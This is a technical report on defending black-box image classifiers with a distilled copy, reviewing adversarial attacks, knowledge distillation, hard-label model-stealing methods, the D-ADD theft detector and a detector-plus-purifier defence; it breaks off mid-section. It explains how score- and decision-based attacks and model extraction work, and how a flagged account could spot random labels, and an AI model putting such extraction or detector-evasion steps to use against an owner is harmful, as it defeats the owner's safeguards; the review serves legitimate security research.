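# Defending Black-Box Image Classifiers with a Distilled Copy

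## The black-box classifier, its attackers and the outside defender

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns an image one class from a fixed list, such as a type of vehicle, a traffic sign or a person's name. It is vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are changes to the pixels, often too small for a person to notice, that make it return a wrong class. Many defences alter the network itself, so defenders need its weights (the numbers set by training) and usually its training data.

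An outsider who has to protect somebody else's classifier may have neither, but can use knowledge distillation instead. The outsider sends images to the deployed classifier, trains a second network to reproduce its answers, and builds a defence using the second network's open weights. This report calls the deployed classifier the *original* and the second network the *copy*. Papers on the subject also call the copy the surrogate, the substitute or the student.

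### Who sees what

The owner trained the original classifier and holds its architecture, weights and training images. Owners have reasons to keep these private. Theagarajan and Bhanu (2021), in *Privacy Preserving Defense For Black Box Classifiers Against On-Line Adversarial Attacks*, cite attacks that reveal whether a particular image was in the training data, which is a serious problem for a face recogniser. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?*, add model inversion, in which someone who has the model's details uses them to recover training data. They also note that medicine already has many trained models, built on hundreds of neuroimaging datasets, and that retraining all of them for robustness is impractical.

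The outside defender can submit an image and read the classifier's answer. The last layer of the network computes one number per class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The answer may contain *scores*, which are the logits or probabilities for every class, or only a *hard label*, which is the top class. Theagarajan and Bhanu allow only hard labels. Their defender does not know the architecture or the weights, though in some of their experiments it holds a quarter or a half of the training images. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-preserving Universal Adversarial Defense for Black-box Models*, let the defender read either labels or logits.

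The two papers differ much more in what they assume about the attacker. Theagarajan and Bhanu assume someone who sees only the final class and knows nothing of the defence. They call this security through obscurity and concede that it is a strong assumption. Li and colleagues assume someone who has the original's structure, parameters and training data, and who redesigns the attack after learning of the defence, which makes it an *adaptive attack*. Their attacker therefore knows more about the original than their defender does. This is reasonable for a guarantee, because one that holds against the stronger attacker also holds against the weaker one. In practice, though, the most likely attacker is probably a customer who has the same access as the defender and can learn just as much by querying the classifier.

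### Measuring a perturbation

Write an image as a list $x$ of pixel values between 0 and 1, its true class as $y$, and the perturbation as $\delta$. The attacker wants $f(x+\delta)\neq y$ while keeping $\delta$ small, or, in a targeted attack, wants $f(x+\delta)$ to be one particular wrong class. "Small" needs a measure, and the usual one is the $\ell_p$ norm, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write as

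$$\|\delta\|_p=\Big(\sum_i|\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p=1$ this is the sum of the absolute changes, and with $p=2$ it is ordinary Euclidean distance. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value. The measured size of a perturbation can depend heavily on the norm. A colour image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values. Shifting every value by 0.01 gives a perturbation of 30.72 in $\ell_1$, about 0.55 in $\ell_2$ and 0.01 in $\ell_\infty$. Changing only one value, from 0 to 1, gives 1 in all three norms. Carlini and Wagner point out that no such norm matches human perception perfectly. In one extreme case, they fooled Inception v3, a well-known photograph classifier, by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

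A defence's guarantee in one norm often gives a much weaker guarantee in another. Converting an $\ell_2$ radius to an $\ell_\infty$ radius, for example, means dividing it by the square root of the number of values in the image. A radius of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image becomes about 0.009, or a little over two brightness levels out of 255. Li and colleagues object that earlier black-box guarantees hold only in $\ell_2$ and leave classifiers open to $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Strictly, those guarantees do cover very small $\ell_\infty$ attacks, but the objection is fair in practice.

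### How attackers manage without the weights

An attacker who has the network's weights can compute the gradient of the loss $J$ with respect to the image $x$. The loss measures how far the network's answer is from the true class $y$, and the gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises. The simplest attack moves every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, $x'=x+\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_xJ(x,y))$. An attacker facing a black box doesn't get this gradient and has to find a substitute.

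If the box returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by finite differences. Let $\ell$ be any quantity that the attacker can compute from the scores, $\mu$ a small step, and $e_i$ the direction that changes only the $i$-th pixel value. Then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{\ell(x+\mu e_i)-\ell(x)}{\mu}.$$

Suppose the original classifier gives a photograph a 0.800 probability of showing a stop sign. The attacker adds 0.01 to one pixel value and queries the classifier again, and the probability falls to 0.797. The estimated gradient for that value is $(0.797-0.800)/0.01=-0.3$. Brightening the pixel makes "stop sign" less likely, so the attacker brightens it. If the estimate were positive, the attacker would darken it. Estimating the full gradient of a CIFAR-10 image takes 3,073 queries, one for the unchanged image and one for each of its 3,072 pixel values, and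 the attacker must estimate it again after each step.

A cheaper variant shifts all the values at once along random directions $u_1,\dots,u_q$ of length one and averages the results. Zhang and colleagues give it as

$$\hat\nabla\ell(x)=\frac1q\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac d\mu\big[\ell(x+\mu u_i)-\ell(x)\big]u_i,$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values. The saving costs precision, because the variance of the estimate grows roughly as $d/q$. Much of the literature on score-based attacks consists of ways to spend queries well. As Theagarajan and Bhanu describe them, ZOO works coordinate by coordinate, while NES and SPSA put an estimated gradient in place of the true one and stay within a fixed budget of queries. SimBA dispenses with the gradient. It picks a random direction from a prepared set, checks from the scores whether the image has moved towards the edge of its class, and adjusts the image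 accordingly.

These methods don't work directly on hard labels. Adding 0.01 to one pixel almost always leaves the label unchanged, so the attacker measures a difference of zero and learns nothing. Decision-based attacks, such as the Boundary attack, avoid this problem by working at the boundary between two classes, where labels do change. The attacker starts with an image that the original classifier already puts in a wrong class, such as a photograph of something else, and blends it with the clean image until the label is about to flip back. The attacker then takes a small random step along the boundary and a small step towards the clean image, and keeps the move only if the label is still wrong. Over many queries, the image comes to look like the clean one but keeps its wrong label. Withholding scores therefore slows attackers down but doesn't stop them.

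Score-based and decision-based attacks are both *query-based*, meaning the attacker builds each perturbation from the original's outputs for many images. In a *transfer attack*, the attacker instead trains a network to mimic the original, computes perturbations using this copy's true gradients, and sends the finished images to the original. Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, attribute the success of transfer attacks to the fact that the same adversarial images often fool different networks trained for the same task. The attacker needs queries to train the copy, but almost none after that for each new adversarial image. The outside defender also trains a copy, but uses it to protect the original.

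In their title, Theagarajan and Bhanu use "on-line" to describe deployed applications in which nobody knows the true class of an incoming image, so the system cannot check its own accuracy as it runs. The word does not mean that attacks are carried out by live queries. The adversarial image may come from a query-based attack, an attacker's copy of the classifier or anywhere else.

### Why the defender needs gradients too

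Adversarial training is perhaps the most direct defence. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (Katzir and Elovici, 2019) describes it in four steps: train the network on ordinary images until it is accurate, generate adversarial examples against it, add them to the training set, and fine-tune the network. Generating the examples normally requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Fine-tuning requires the gradient with respect to the weights, and the right to change them. An outside defender could approximate the image gradient with enough queries but cannot fine-tune the network.

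A *purifier* looks more promising. This is a module that alters an incoming image to remove any adversarial perturbation and then passes it on, so the original stays as it is. The trouble comes in training it. Zhang and colleagues start from a loss that Hadi Salman and colleagues proposed in 2020 for a denoiser $D$ placed in front of a classifier $f$. With random noise $\eta$ and a weighting factor $\gamma$, it reads

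$$\|D(x+\eta)-x\|_2^2+\gamma\,\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f(D(x+\eta)),f(x)\big).$$

The left-hand term trains the denoiser $D$ to produce a faithful picture. It involves only the images and the denoiser, so anyone can compute its gradient. The right-hand term, a cross-entropy, trains $D$ so that the classifier $f$ gives the same answer for the denoised picture as for the original clean one. To improve $D$ on this term, the defender must know how the answer of $f$ changes with its input, but the black box hides that information. The defender could drop the term, but then the denoiser would get no training signal about which details the classifier relies on.

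The defender could try to estimate the missing gradient by finite differences, as attackers do. When Zhang and colleagues did this directly on CIFAR-10, with 192 random directions per estimate, accuracy on unattacked images was 44.81 per cent, against 71.80 per cent for the same method with true gradients. At 193 queries an image, one pass through the 50,000 training images also needs about 9.65 million queries, whereas labelling the same images once for a copy needs 50,000. Zhang and colleagues then developed a better version, which estimates gradients in a space with fewer dimensions. Using a copy lets the defender compute any number of gradients without querying the original again, but the approach depends on the copy's gradients being close enough to the original's.

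### Ordinary distillation

Distillation began as a way to shrink networks. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a small network, the student, on the outputs of a large one, the teacher. They argued that the teacher's probabilities for the wrong classes carry information. For example, a teacher is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but far more likely to do so than to mistake it for a carrot. A student that learns such ratios learns something about how the teacher generalises. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) adds that high probabilities for several classes suggest that an image is close to the boundary between them.

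A well-trained network usually puts nearly all its probability on one class, which hides the ratios. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide the logits $z_k$ by a temperature $T$ before the softmax:

$$q_k(T)=\frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j\exp(z_j/T)}.$$

Logits of 3, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 at the normal temperature of 1. At $T=4$ they give 0.481, 0.292 and 0.227. The order has not changed, but the lesser classes now weigh enough to influence training. With $p(T)$ for the teacher's softened probabilities, $q(T)$ for the student's, $y$ for the true label and $H(a,b)=-\sum_k a_k\log b_k$ for the cross-entropy, the student minimises

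$$\alpha\,T^2H\big(p(T),q(T)\big)+(1-\alpha)\,H\big(y,q(1)\big).$$

The factor $T^2$ compensates for the gradients of the softened part, which shrink as $1/T^2$. Without it, changing the temperature would also change the balance between the two parts. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a considerably lower weight on the true labels.

In "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network", a large network made 67 test errors on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and a smaller network with ordinary training made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's outputs at a temperature of 20. In another test, the researchers removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected one bias term, it still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test set. This is encouraging for a defender who lacks pictures of some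 classes, though the researchers chose the correction by looking at test performance, and the smaller network had soft targets to learn from.

An outside defender may not have those. With logits, the defender can soften the answers at any temperature $T$. The defender can do the same with probabilities by raising each to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to sum to one. Hard labels include no probabilities to soften, so the defender has to drop the softened part of the loss and train the copy in the ordinary way, using the original's top class in place of the true label.

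### Defensive distillation is something else

Defending a classifier with a distilled copy has been confused with a similarly named method that Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. In that method, the owner trains a network at high temperature, relabels the same training images with its probabilities, trains a second network of identical architecture on those labels, and deploys the second network at temperature 1. This requires the owner's training data and puts a new network into service. The distillation itself was supposed to make the network resist attack, and at first it seemed to. In the paper's tests, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89 to 0.45 per cent on an MNIST network and from 87.89 to 5.11 per cent on a CIFAR-10 network.

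Carlini and Wagner (2016) broke this defence in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They traced its apparent protection to the size of the logits. Training at a temperature of 100 makes the logits roughly a hundred times larger, so at temperature 1 the softmax saturates and its gradients almost vanish. The adversarial images still existed, but the attack could no longer find them. Once they divided the logits by 100 and made two other small changes, their targeted attack succeeded on 96.4 per cent of MNIST images, compared with 86 per cent for the same attack on a network trained without distillation. A month later, their longer paper reported 100 per cent success with stronger attacks.

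Papernot and McDaniel acknowledged in 2017 that attackers could evade the defence, both in this way and with transfer attacks from an undefended copy. Katzir and Elovici later found that even a simple targeted gradient-sign attack can evade it, but argued that it is highly effective against untargeted ones. Their claim about untargeted attacks can hold only for those computed from the protected network's own gradients, because transfer attacks don't use those gradients.

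This failure does not refute defences built on a copy, because their designers distil to obtain usable gradients, and the protection has to come from whatever they build afterwards. But it is a good reason to distrust any defence that its designers have tested only against attacks that already existed.

### Two uses for a copy

A defender can use the copy as a stand-in during training or as a replacement for the original. With a stand-in, the defender trains a protective module against the copy, then places it in front of the original, which continues to answer users. Theagarajan and Bhanu do this with a detector and a set of purifiers, and DBMA, a system from 2024, does it with a module that filters and rebuilds images. Users keep the original's accuracy on clean images, minus any loss the module causes. Li and colleagues instead replace the original with the copy, which they harden with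 randomized smoothing, a method that classifies many noisy versions of an image and returns the most frequent class. Users then get the copy's mistakes instead of the original's, and the owner has to let a network trained by someone else answer them.

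## Building the copy from the original's answers

The defender makes the copy the same way whether it is a stand-in or a replacement. The defender chooses images, stores the original's answer to each, and trains a network on the pairs until the copy stops improving or the query budget runs out. The budget is the number of queries the owner will tolerate or the defender can pay for.

Theagarajan and Bhanu assume that the original's weights stay fixed after training, so the same image always gets the same answer and one query per image is enough. If the owner retrains the classifier, the stored answers go out of date and the defender has to start again. The copy doesn't need to have the same architecture as the original. Theagarajan and Bhanu copy a ResNet into a VGG, an image network with a rather different design, and Li and colleagues copy ResNets of 18, 34 and 50 layers into an 18-layer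 ResNet.

### What the copy has to match

Li and colleagues state the aim precisely. Write $T$ for the original, $A$ for the copy and $\theta$ for the copy's weights. The defender wants

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb P_x\big[\arg\max_k T_k(x)\neq\arg\max_k A_k(x)\big],$$

the lowest possible probability that the two networks put an image in different classes. Nobody can train a network on this quantity directly. A tiny change in the weights almost never changes the top class, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. The defender has to minimise something smoother instead.

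With hard labels, the usual loss is the cross-entropy $-\log q_{\hat y}$, where $\hat y$ is the class the original returned and $q_{\hat y}$ is the copy's probability for it. With logits, Li and colleagues use the $\ell_1$ loss $\sum_k|t_k-a_k|$, where $t_k$ and $a_k$ are the original's and the copy's logits for class $k$.

Cross-entropy on the hard label and $\ell_1$ loss on the logits can rank copies in opposite orders. Suppose the original's logits for an image are 3, 1 and 0. A copy with logits 2, 1.5 and 0 gives the top class a probability of 0.574, so its cross-entropy is 0.555, and its $\ell_1$ loss is 1.5. A copy with logits 10, 0 and 0 has a cross-entropy of about 0.0001 but an $\ell_1$ loss of 8. The second copy scores better on cross-entropy even though it is far too confident and has lost the original's ranking of the other two classes. Both copies get the top class right for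 this image, but the difference may matter a great deal to a defender who wants gradients, because gradients depend on all the scores.

Li and colleagues say they chose the $\ell_1$ loss for a different reason, to avoid vanishing gradients. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to a logit is the copy's probability minus the target, so it shrinks as the copy gets close. The gradient of the $\ell_1$ loss is plus or minus one however small the gap. But the $\ell_1$ loss needs the original's logits, so a defender who gets only hard labels can't use it. A defender who gets probabilities can recover the logits up to an unknown constant, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, and can remove that constant by subtracting each set's mean before comparing the two sets of logits.

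### What the defender knows about the training data

Theagarajan and Bhanu describe three cases, KD-1, KD-2 and KD-3 (KD stands for knowledge distillation). The cases differ in what the defender knows about the images the owner used.

In KD-1, the defender knows the class names and holds a quarter or a half of the training images from each class. The defender trains a DCGAN, a generative network, on these images to produce new ones that resemble them. The original labels the generated images, and the defender adds them to the real ones until each class is as large as in the owner's set. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so a defender with a quarter of them (1,250) needs 3,750 generated ones per class. Labeling these for all ten classes takes at least 37,500 queries to the original.

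| Original trained on | Original's accuracy (%) | Copy: a quarter of the images | Copy: a quarter plus generated images | Copy: half plus generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 93.51 | 77.16 | 89.67 | 91.63 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.31 | 58.16 | 85.79 | 88.42 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 96.45 | 68.80 | 90.34 | 91.79 |

The generated images add 27.6 points on CIFAR-10, which is surprising because the generative network was trained on only the same quarter of the images. Part of the gain must come from the original's answers to new inputs, and part probably comes from the added variety, which makes it harder for the copy to memorise 12,500 pictures. A fair control would be a copy trained on the quarter with heavy cropping, mirroring and recolouring. Until someone runs this control, the 27.6 points are best read as an upper limit on the generative network's contribution.

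In KD-2, the defender has no training images but knows the class names and the domain, meaning the classifier's application. The defender searches public collections for pictures of those classes, which usually come with human labels, and replaces those labels with the original's answers. Theagarajan and Bhanu cite earlier findings that copies trained on human labels match the teacher less well, and suggest that the teacher's mistakes have a regularising effect. A simpler explanation is that the copy is supposed to reproduce the teacher's mistakes, which human labels leave out.

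The main test of KD-2 uses MIO-TCD, a set of vehicle photographs from traffic cameras in the United States and Canada. The original was trained on one part of the set and reached 94.68 per cent accuracy. The copy was trained on another part and reached 84.51 per cent, or 89.04 per cent when the defender also had half of the original's training images. Both parts come from the same project and the same sort of camera, so this is a fairly easy test. A defender who had only car advertisements would probably do worse. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, the original reached only 46.79 per cent and the copy 40.85 per cent.

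KD-3 is for cases where the owner won't name the classes, as with a face recogniser whose list of people is secret. The defender knows the number of classes and the domain. Theagarajan and Bhanu trained an original on 100 celebrities from MS-Celeb, a large set of celebrity faces, and sent it pictures of other celebrities. The original had no "unknown" class, so it assigned every stranger to one of its 100 people. A copy trained on these assignments recognised the 100 people with 74.58 per cent accuracy, against 90.32 per cent for the original and 1 per cent for guessing. The copy's training set contained no pictures of those people, apart from any that the collection had filed under the wrong name. Presumably the strangers labelled as person 17 tend to share features with person 17, and the copy can learn those features from thousands of such pictures. This resembles the digit test by Hinton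 and colleagues, in which a network recognised 3s without having been trained on any, except that the copy here had only hard labels to learn from. Adding half of the original's own training pictures raised the copy's accuracy only to 76.40 per cent.

### Twenty million queries for 50,000 images

The copies in DUCD, Li and colleagues' system, come much closer to their originals in accuracy. A ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 reached 93.15 per cent, and its copy reached 93.01 per cent. However, this is the easiest case because the copy learned from the same images as the original, whereas in the paper's own scenario the owner won't share training data.

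Li and colleagues also tried two harder cases. In one, they trained the original on half of the CIFAR-10 training set and gave the defender the other half. The original reached 89.92 per cent and the copy 89.67, so the defender lost almost no accuracy by using different images of exactly the same kind. In the other, the defender used CIFAR-10.1, a set of about 2,000 similar photographs with a slightly different distribution. The copy reached 89.07 per cent, about four points below the original in that case. For a ResNet-50, the gap was nearly six points.

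The query budgets were 2 million for the digit sets MNIST and SVHN and 20 million for CIFAR-10, or 400 for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Training probably makes 400 passes through the set and counts a query each time an image comes up. If the defender crops or mirrors the images afresh on each pass, every query brings new information and all 20 million are needed. If the images stay the same, a fixed classifier would return the same answers on every pass, so the defender could store 50,000 answers and avoid 99.75 per cent of the queries. With CIFAR-10.1, the budget comes to about 10,000 queries per image, and almost all of the useful ones would have to be for altered versions.

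At an assumed price of $1 per thousand images and a rate of ten images a second, 50,000 queries would cost $50 and take 83 minutes, while 20 million would cost $20,000 and take 23 days. Twenty million queries would also be enough for two passes through CIFAR-10 with gradients estimated by finite differences, so at that number the copy loses much of its advantage over that method.

### Copying without suitable images

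A defender who has no pictures of the right classes can send the original whatever photographs are available. *Black-Box Ripper* (Bărbălău, Cosma and colleagues, 2020) tested this on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 82.5 per cent accuracy, using photographs from CIFAR-100 and leaving out the classes that match those of CIFAR-10. A copy trained directly on the original's answers to 90 of these classes reached 74.5 per cent accuracy, while a copy trained on only six reached 36.4 per cent.

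Their own method, Black-Box Ripper, changes the images until the original is confident about them. It needs scores. The defender first trains a generative network on the foreign photographs. This network turns a list of random numbers, the latent vector, into a picture. To produce a training image for the class "frog", the defender then runs an evolutionary search:

1. Draw 30 latent vectors, generate their pictures and send these to the original.
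2. For each picture, compute the squared distance between the returned probabilities and the ideal answer, which is 1 for "frog" and 0 for everything else.
3. Keep the ten best vectors, make 20 altered copies of them by adding random noise, and query the original again.
4. Stop when the best distance falls below 0.02, or after ten rounds, and use the best picture with its scores as a training example.

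The search helps most when the defender's pictures are least suitable. With 90 foreign classes, it raised the copy's accuracy to 79.0 per cent. With six, it raised the copy's accuracy to 69.9 per cent, nearly twice the accuracy it reached when the photographs were sent unchanged.

The generated pictures can be odd. In a test with ten species of monkey, the generative network had been trained only on cats and dogs. One search produced a picture of a cat surrounded by leaves and branches, which the original classified as a common squirrel monkey with 99.37 per cent confidence. Another turned a dog's snout into a red stain, and the original classified the result as a bald uakari, a monkey with a red face, with 99.98 per cent confidence. A copy trained on such pictures correctly identified 71.6 per cent of real monkey photos, compared with 77.4 per cent for the original.

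Bărbălău and colleagues aimed for accuracy and set no limit on queries. Going by their settings, one training image can take 230 queries, 30 at the start and 20 in each of ten rounds. A set of 50,000 images could take 11.5 million queries.

### Copying from hard labels alone

Black-Box Ripper's search fails on hard labels because they don't show whether one image is slightly more like a frog than another. Wang (2021), in *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation from a Decision-Based Black-Box Model*, gets around this by reconstructing scores from distances. The method blends an image that the original classifies as a dog with one it classifies as a cat, and uses binary search to find the point where the label changes. The distance from the dog image to that point measures how close the image is to being classified as a cat. A version that needs more queries then moves along the boundary to look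 for a closer point, much as a decision-based attack does.

Let $r_n$ be the distance from an image of class $m$ to the boundary with class $n$, and let $S=\sum_{n\neq m}1/r_n$. Wang sets the artificial logits to

$$a_m=\frac1S,\qquad a_n=\frac{1}{r_nS^2}\quad(n\neq m),$$

and applies a softmax with a temperature of 0.3. Suppose a dog image lies at distance 2 from "cat" and 8 from "truck". Then $S=0.625$, the logits are 1.6, 1.28 and 0.32, and the probabilities are 0.736 for dog, 0.253 for cat and 0.010 for truck. The defender now has soft labels for ordinary distillation, even though the original never returned a score.

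On CIFAR-10, an original with 79.30 per cent accuracy gave a copy with 78.30 per cent, slightly better than the 77.81 that Wang got by distilling from real scores. But the same small network reached 77.28 per cent when Wang trained it on the true labels without querying the original, so the queries added only about one point. The boundary search takes around 100 queries per image in its simple form and 1,000 to 20,000 in the version that produced this result. When Wang replaced the training images with random noise pushed away from the original's boundaries, the copy reached 59.46 per cent.

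*Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, 2022) reports that this last method needs about 4 billion queries, and reduces the number to about 8 million. It returns to plain cross-entropy on hard labels and focuses on improving the images. A generative network starts from unrelated photographs, or even from computer-drawn shapes on a plain background. Improving this network would normally require gradients from the original, but the method uses the half-trained copy's gradients instead. These become a better guide as the copy improves. An extra term in the loss spreads the generated images evenly over the classes, because a copy can't learn a class that rarely appears in the answers. *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this method against a CIFAR-10 classifier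 with 94.27 per cent accuracy, and the copy reached 89.01 per cent. On the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the original had 74.53 per cent accuracy and the copy 68.71 per cent.

In late 2023, Yuan, Chen and colleagues also did without the starting photographs and shapes in *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack*. Before sending each generated image to the original, they alter it to make the copy as uncertain about it as possible, reasoning that such images lie near the boundaries between classes. With 38.4 million queries, the copy reached 77.86 per cent accuracy, compared with the original's 82.57. Halving the number of queries lowered accuracy by two to four points.

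Hard labels are enough to make a fairly accurate copy, but doing so takes millions of queries. The originals in these tests are modest networks, and even the 2025 tests used at most 100 classes. Wang expected copying without training images to need too much computation on large datasets. We can't reliably estimate from these results how many queries it would take to copy a classifier with thousands of classes.

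### Equal accuracy is not agreement

All these results compare the copy's accuracy with the original's. The defender needs *agreement*, the share of images on which the two give the same class, right or wrong. Li and colleagues set agreement as their goal in the formula above but report a ratio of accuracies, 99.84 per cent for the ResNet-34. By that measure, Wang's small network would score 97.5 per cent as a copy, even though it was trained on true labels without querying the original. Such a ratio mostly shows that both networks are competent at the same task.

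One of the MNIST results makes the point neatly. The original scored 99.65 per cent, its copy 100.00, and the ratio came to 100.35 per cent. A perfect imitation would have scored 99.65 and made the same 35 mistakes in 10,000. This copy, if the figure is right, disagreed with the original on every one of them. (A perfect score on MNIST would be remarkable, so a slip in the table seems more likely.)

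Accuracies do put limits on disagreement. If the original is wrong on a share $e_T$ of the images and the copy on a share $e_A$, then

$$|e_T-e_A|\;\le\;\text{disagreement}\;\le\;e_T+e_A$$

as long as the sum is no more than one. Disagreement is lowest when the less accurate network repeats all of the other's mistakes, class for class, and adds a few of its own. It is highest when the two never fail on the same image. For error rates of 6.85 and 6.99 per cent, the limits are 0.14 and 13.84 per cent, or anything from 14 to 1,384 images in a test set of 10,000. The table applies the formula to the CIFAR-10 copies.

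| Copy made by | Images used | Original (%) | Copy (%) | Possible disagreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theagarajan and Bhanu | A quarter of the training images, plus generated ones | 95.31 | 85.79 | 9.52–18.90 |
| Li and colleagues | All training images | 93.15 | 93.01 | 0.14–13.84 |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10.1 | 93.15 | 89.07 | 4.08–17.78 |
| Bărbălău and colleagues | Generated, from 90 foreign classes | 82.5 | 79.0 | 3.5–38.5 |
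| Wang | All training images | 79.30 | 78.30 | 1.00–42.40 |
| Mei and colleagues, with the method of Sanyal and colleagues | Generated | 94.27 | 89.01 | 5.26–16.72 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Generated, without any photographs | 82.57 | 77.86 | 4.71–39.57 |

The actual disagreement rates are probably well below the upper limits, because networks tend to misclassify the same difficult images. Disagreement is easier to measure than accuracy because it doesn't require true labels. The defender runs both networks on images not used in training and counts how often their answers differ. With 10,000 images and a disagreement rate of 5 per cent, the sampling error is about 0.4 percentage points either way. A defender who can make 20 million queries can make another 10,000, and should do so before building a defence on the copy, because a defence fitted to the copy's boundaries may fail where the original's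 boundaries differ.

### The owner's countermeasures

The procedure is the same whether it is used to defend a model or to steal one. Sanyal, Bărbălău, Yuan and their colleagues all present their methods as model stealing, in which a customer uses a paid service to train a competing model. In both cases, the owner's query log shows one account sending huge numbers of unusual images.

Owners have several ways to interfere. They can withhold scores, which stops Black-Box Ripper and the $\ell_1$ loss but not copying from hard labels. They can distort the scores while keeping the top class correct, and that has the same weakness. Mei and colleagues go further with a system called D-ADD, which gives false answers to suspicious accounts. For each account, it keeps the features (the classifier's internal description of an image) of the most recent queries, 64 of them in most of the tests. It groups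 these by predicted class and compares their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ with the values $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ for the owner's training images of that class:

$$d=\|\mu_r-\mu\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\big[\Sigma_r+\Sigma-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma)^{1/2}\big].$$

It then averages these distances, weighting each class by its number of queries. If the result is too high, the account gets random labels.

On CIFAR-10, the system cut the accuracy of copies made by three stealing methods from 87–91 per cent to 10–11 per cent, no better than guessing among ten classes. The original's accuracy for ordinary users stayed at 94.27 per cent. The system relies on honest users sending images more like the training data than thieves do. An honest defender may well break that assumption, because KD-3 sends a face recogniser the faces of people it wasn't trained to recognise, and the generated images in KD-1 could also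 look suspicious. Mixing in genuine images helps only a little. When Mei and colleagues mixed 5,000 genuine images with foreign ones, so that one image in ten was genuine, the copy reached 25.88 per cent accuracy. A copy trained on the 5,000 genuine images alone reached 70.77 per cent.

A defender whose account has been flagged may not notice that the labels it receives are random, because a random label looks like any other answer. Sending some images twice would expose a system that draws a new label each time, and including a few images whose class is obvious would expose most other systems that return random labels.

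Sanyal and colleagues cite theoretical work in which Chandrasekaran and others conclude that extraction is inevitable, since any reasonably accurate model leaks information through its answers. D-ADD doesn't refute this, because it protects the model by no longer giving suspected accounts accurate answers, and Mei and colleagues accept that it works only under certain conditions. Even if copying is always technically possible, terms of service can forbid it, so in practice an outside defender needs the owner's consent. The owner can then exempt the defender's account from detection and return logits to that account alone, which would make a much better copy possible. The owner also has to accept that a working imitation of the product, with open weights, will be stored on somebody else's computers.

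### How much privacy the copy preserves

Theagarajan and Bhanu describe their defence as "privacy-preserving" in their title, as do Li and colleagues. The description fits the weights, which the owner never hands over, but it fits the training data less well. The defender in KD-1 holds up to half of that data, and the most accurate DUCD copies learned from all of it.

Li and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the copy reveals less about the training data than the original does. They test this with membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a given image was in the training set. Guessing is right 50 per cent of the time. The attack was right about 57 per cent of the time against the original and about 52 per cent against the copy. When they built the copy from a different dataset and hardened it with randomized smoothing, the figure fell below 51 per cent.

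The improvement is real but small, because the attack was weak to begin with. Average accuracy can also hide serious leaks. An attacker who identifies 4 per cent of the images with certainty and guesses the rest is right only 52 per cent of the time, yet the people in that 4 per cent are exposed. A better test would report how many members of the training set the attacker can identify with almost no false alarms.

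The benefit also depends on how the defender uses the copy. If the copy replaces the original, as in DUCD, outsiders can query only the copy, so the lower figure applies to them. If the original stays in service behind a purifier, outsiders still receive its answers, and the test on the copy is little evidence of what those answers reveal. In either case, the defender has the copy's weights. Sanyal and colleagues list membership inference and model inversion among the attacks that the holder of a stolen copy can attempt, and the holder of an authorised copy can attempt them too.

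## A detector and purifiers trained on the copy

An ordinary purifier alters each image once, without checking whether the perturbation is gone. Theagarajan and Bhanu try to solve this with a loop that measures how suspicious an image looks, purifies it if necessary and measures it again. In a 2020 workshop paper, they had already protected face recognisers with a group of purifiers and a copy trained on public photographs. The 2021 system extends the idea to traffic signs, vehicles, clothing and general photographs.

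### One image through the loop

Suppose a photograph of a traffic sign arrives. The system handles it as follows:

1. A detector, which is a neural network the defender has trained, computes two uncertainty values for the image.
2. If neither value exceeds its threshold, the image goes to the original, and the user gets the original's answer.
3. If either value exceeds its threshold, several purifiers each produce a cleaned version, and the system averages these versions pixel by pixel.
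4. The detector measures the averaged image, and the system goes back to step 2.
5. If the image still exceeds a threshold after $M$ rounds of purification, the system rejects it.

The defender queries the original classifier at most once per incoming image, so the defender does the extra computing. With $M=3$, the value used for traffic signs, an image that the detector keeps flagging goes through the purifiers three times and the detector four times.

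Some applications can tolerate rejected images better than others. A face-recognition gate can take another photograph, but a car approaching a junction has to respond to the sign even if the detector rejects the image.

### Measuring uncertainty

The detector is a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a fixed number. Here, each distribution is a Gaussian with its own mean and variance. To classify an image, the system draws a full set of weights from these distributions and runs the network, repeating both steps $S$ times. The answers vary slightly between draws, and this variation provides useful information.

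Theagarajan and Bhanu train the detector with a method called Bayes by Backprop. It looks for the means and variances, together written $\theta$, that minimise

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\theta(w|D)\,\|\,p(w)\big)-\mathbb E_{q_\theta(w|D)}\big[\log p(D|w)\big].$$

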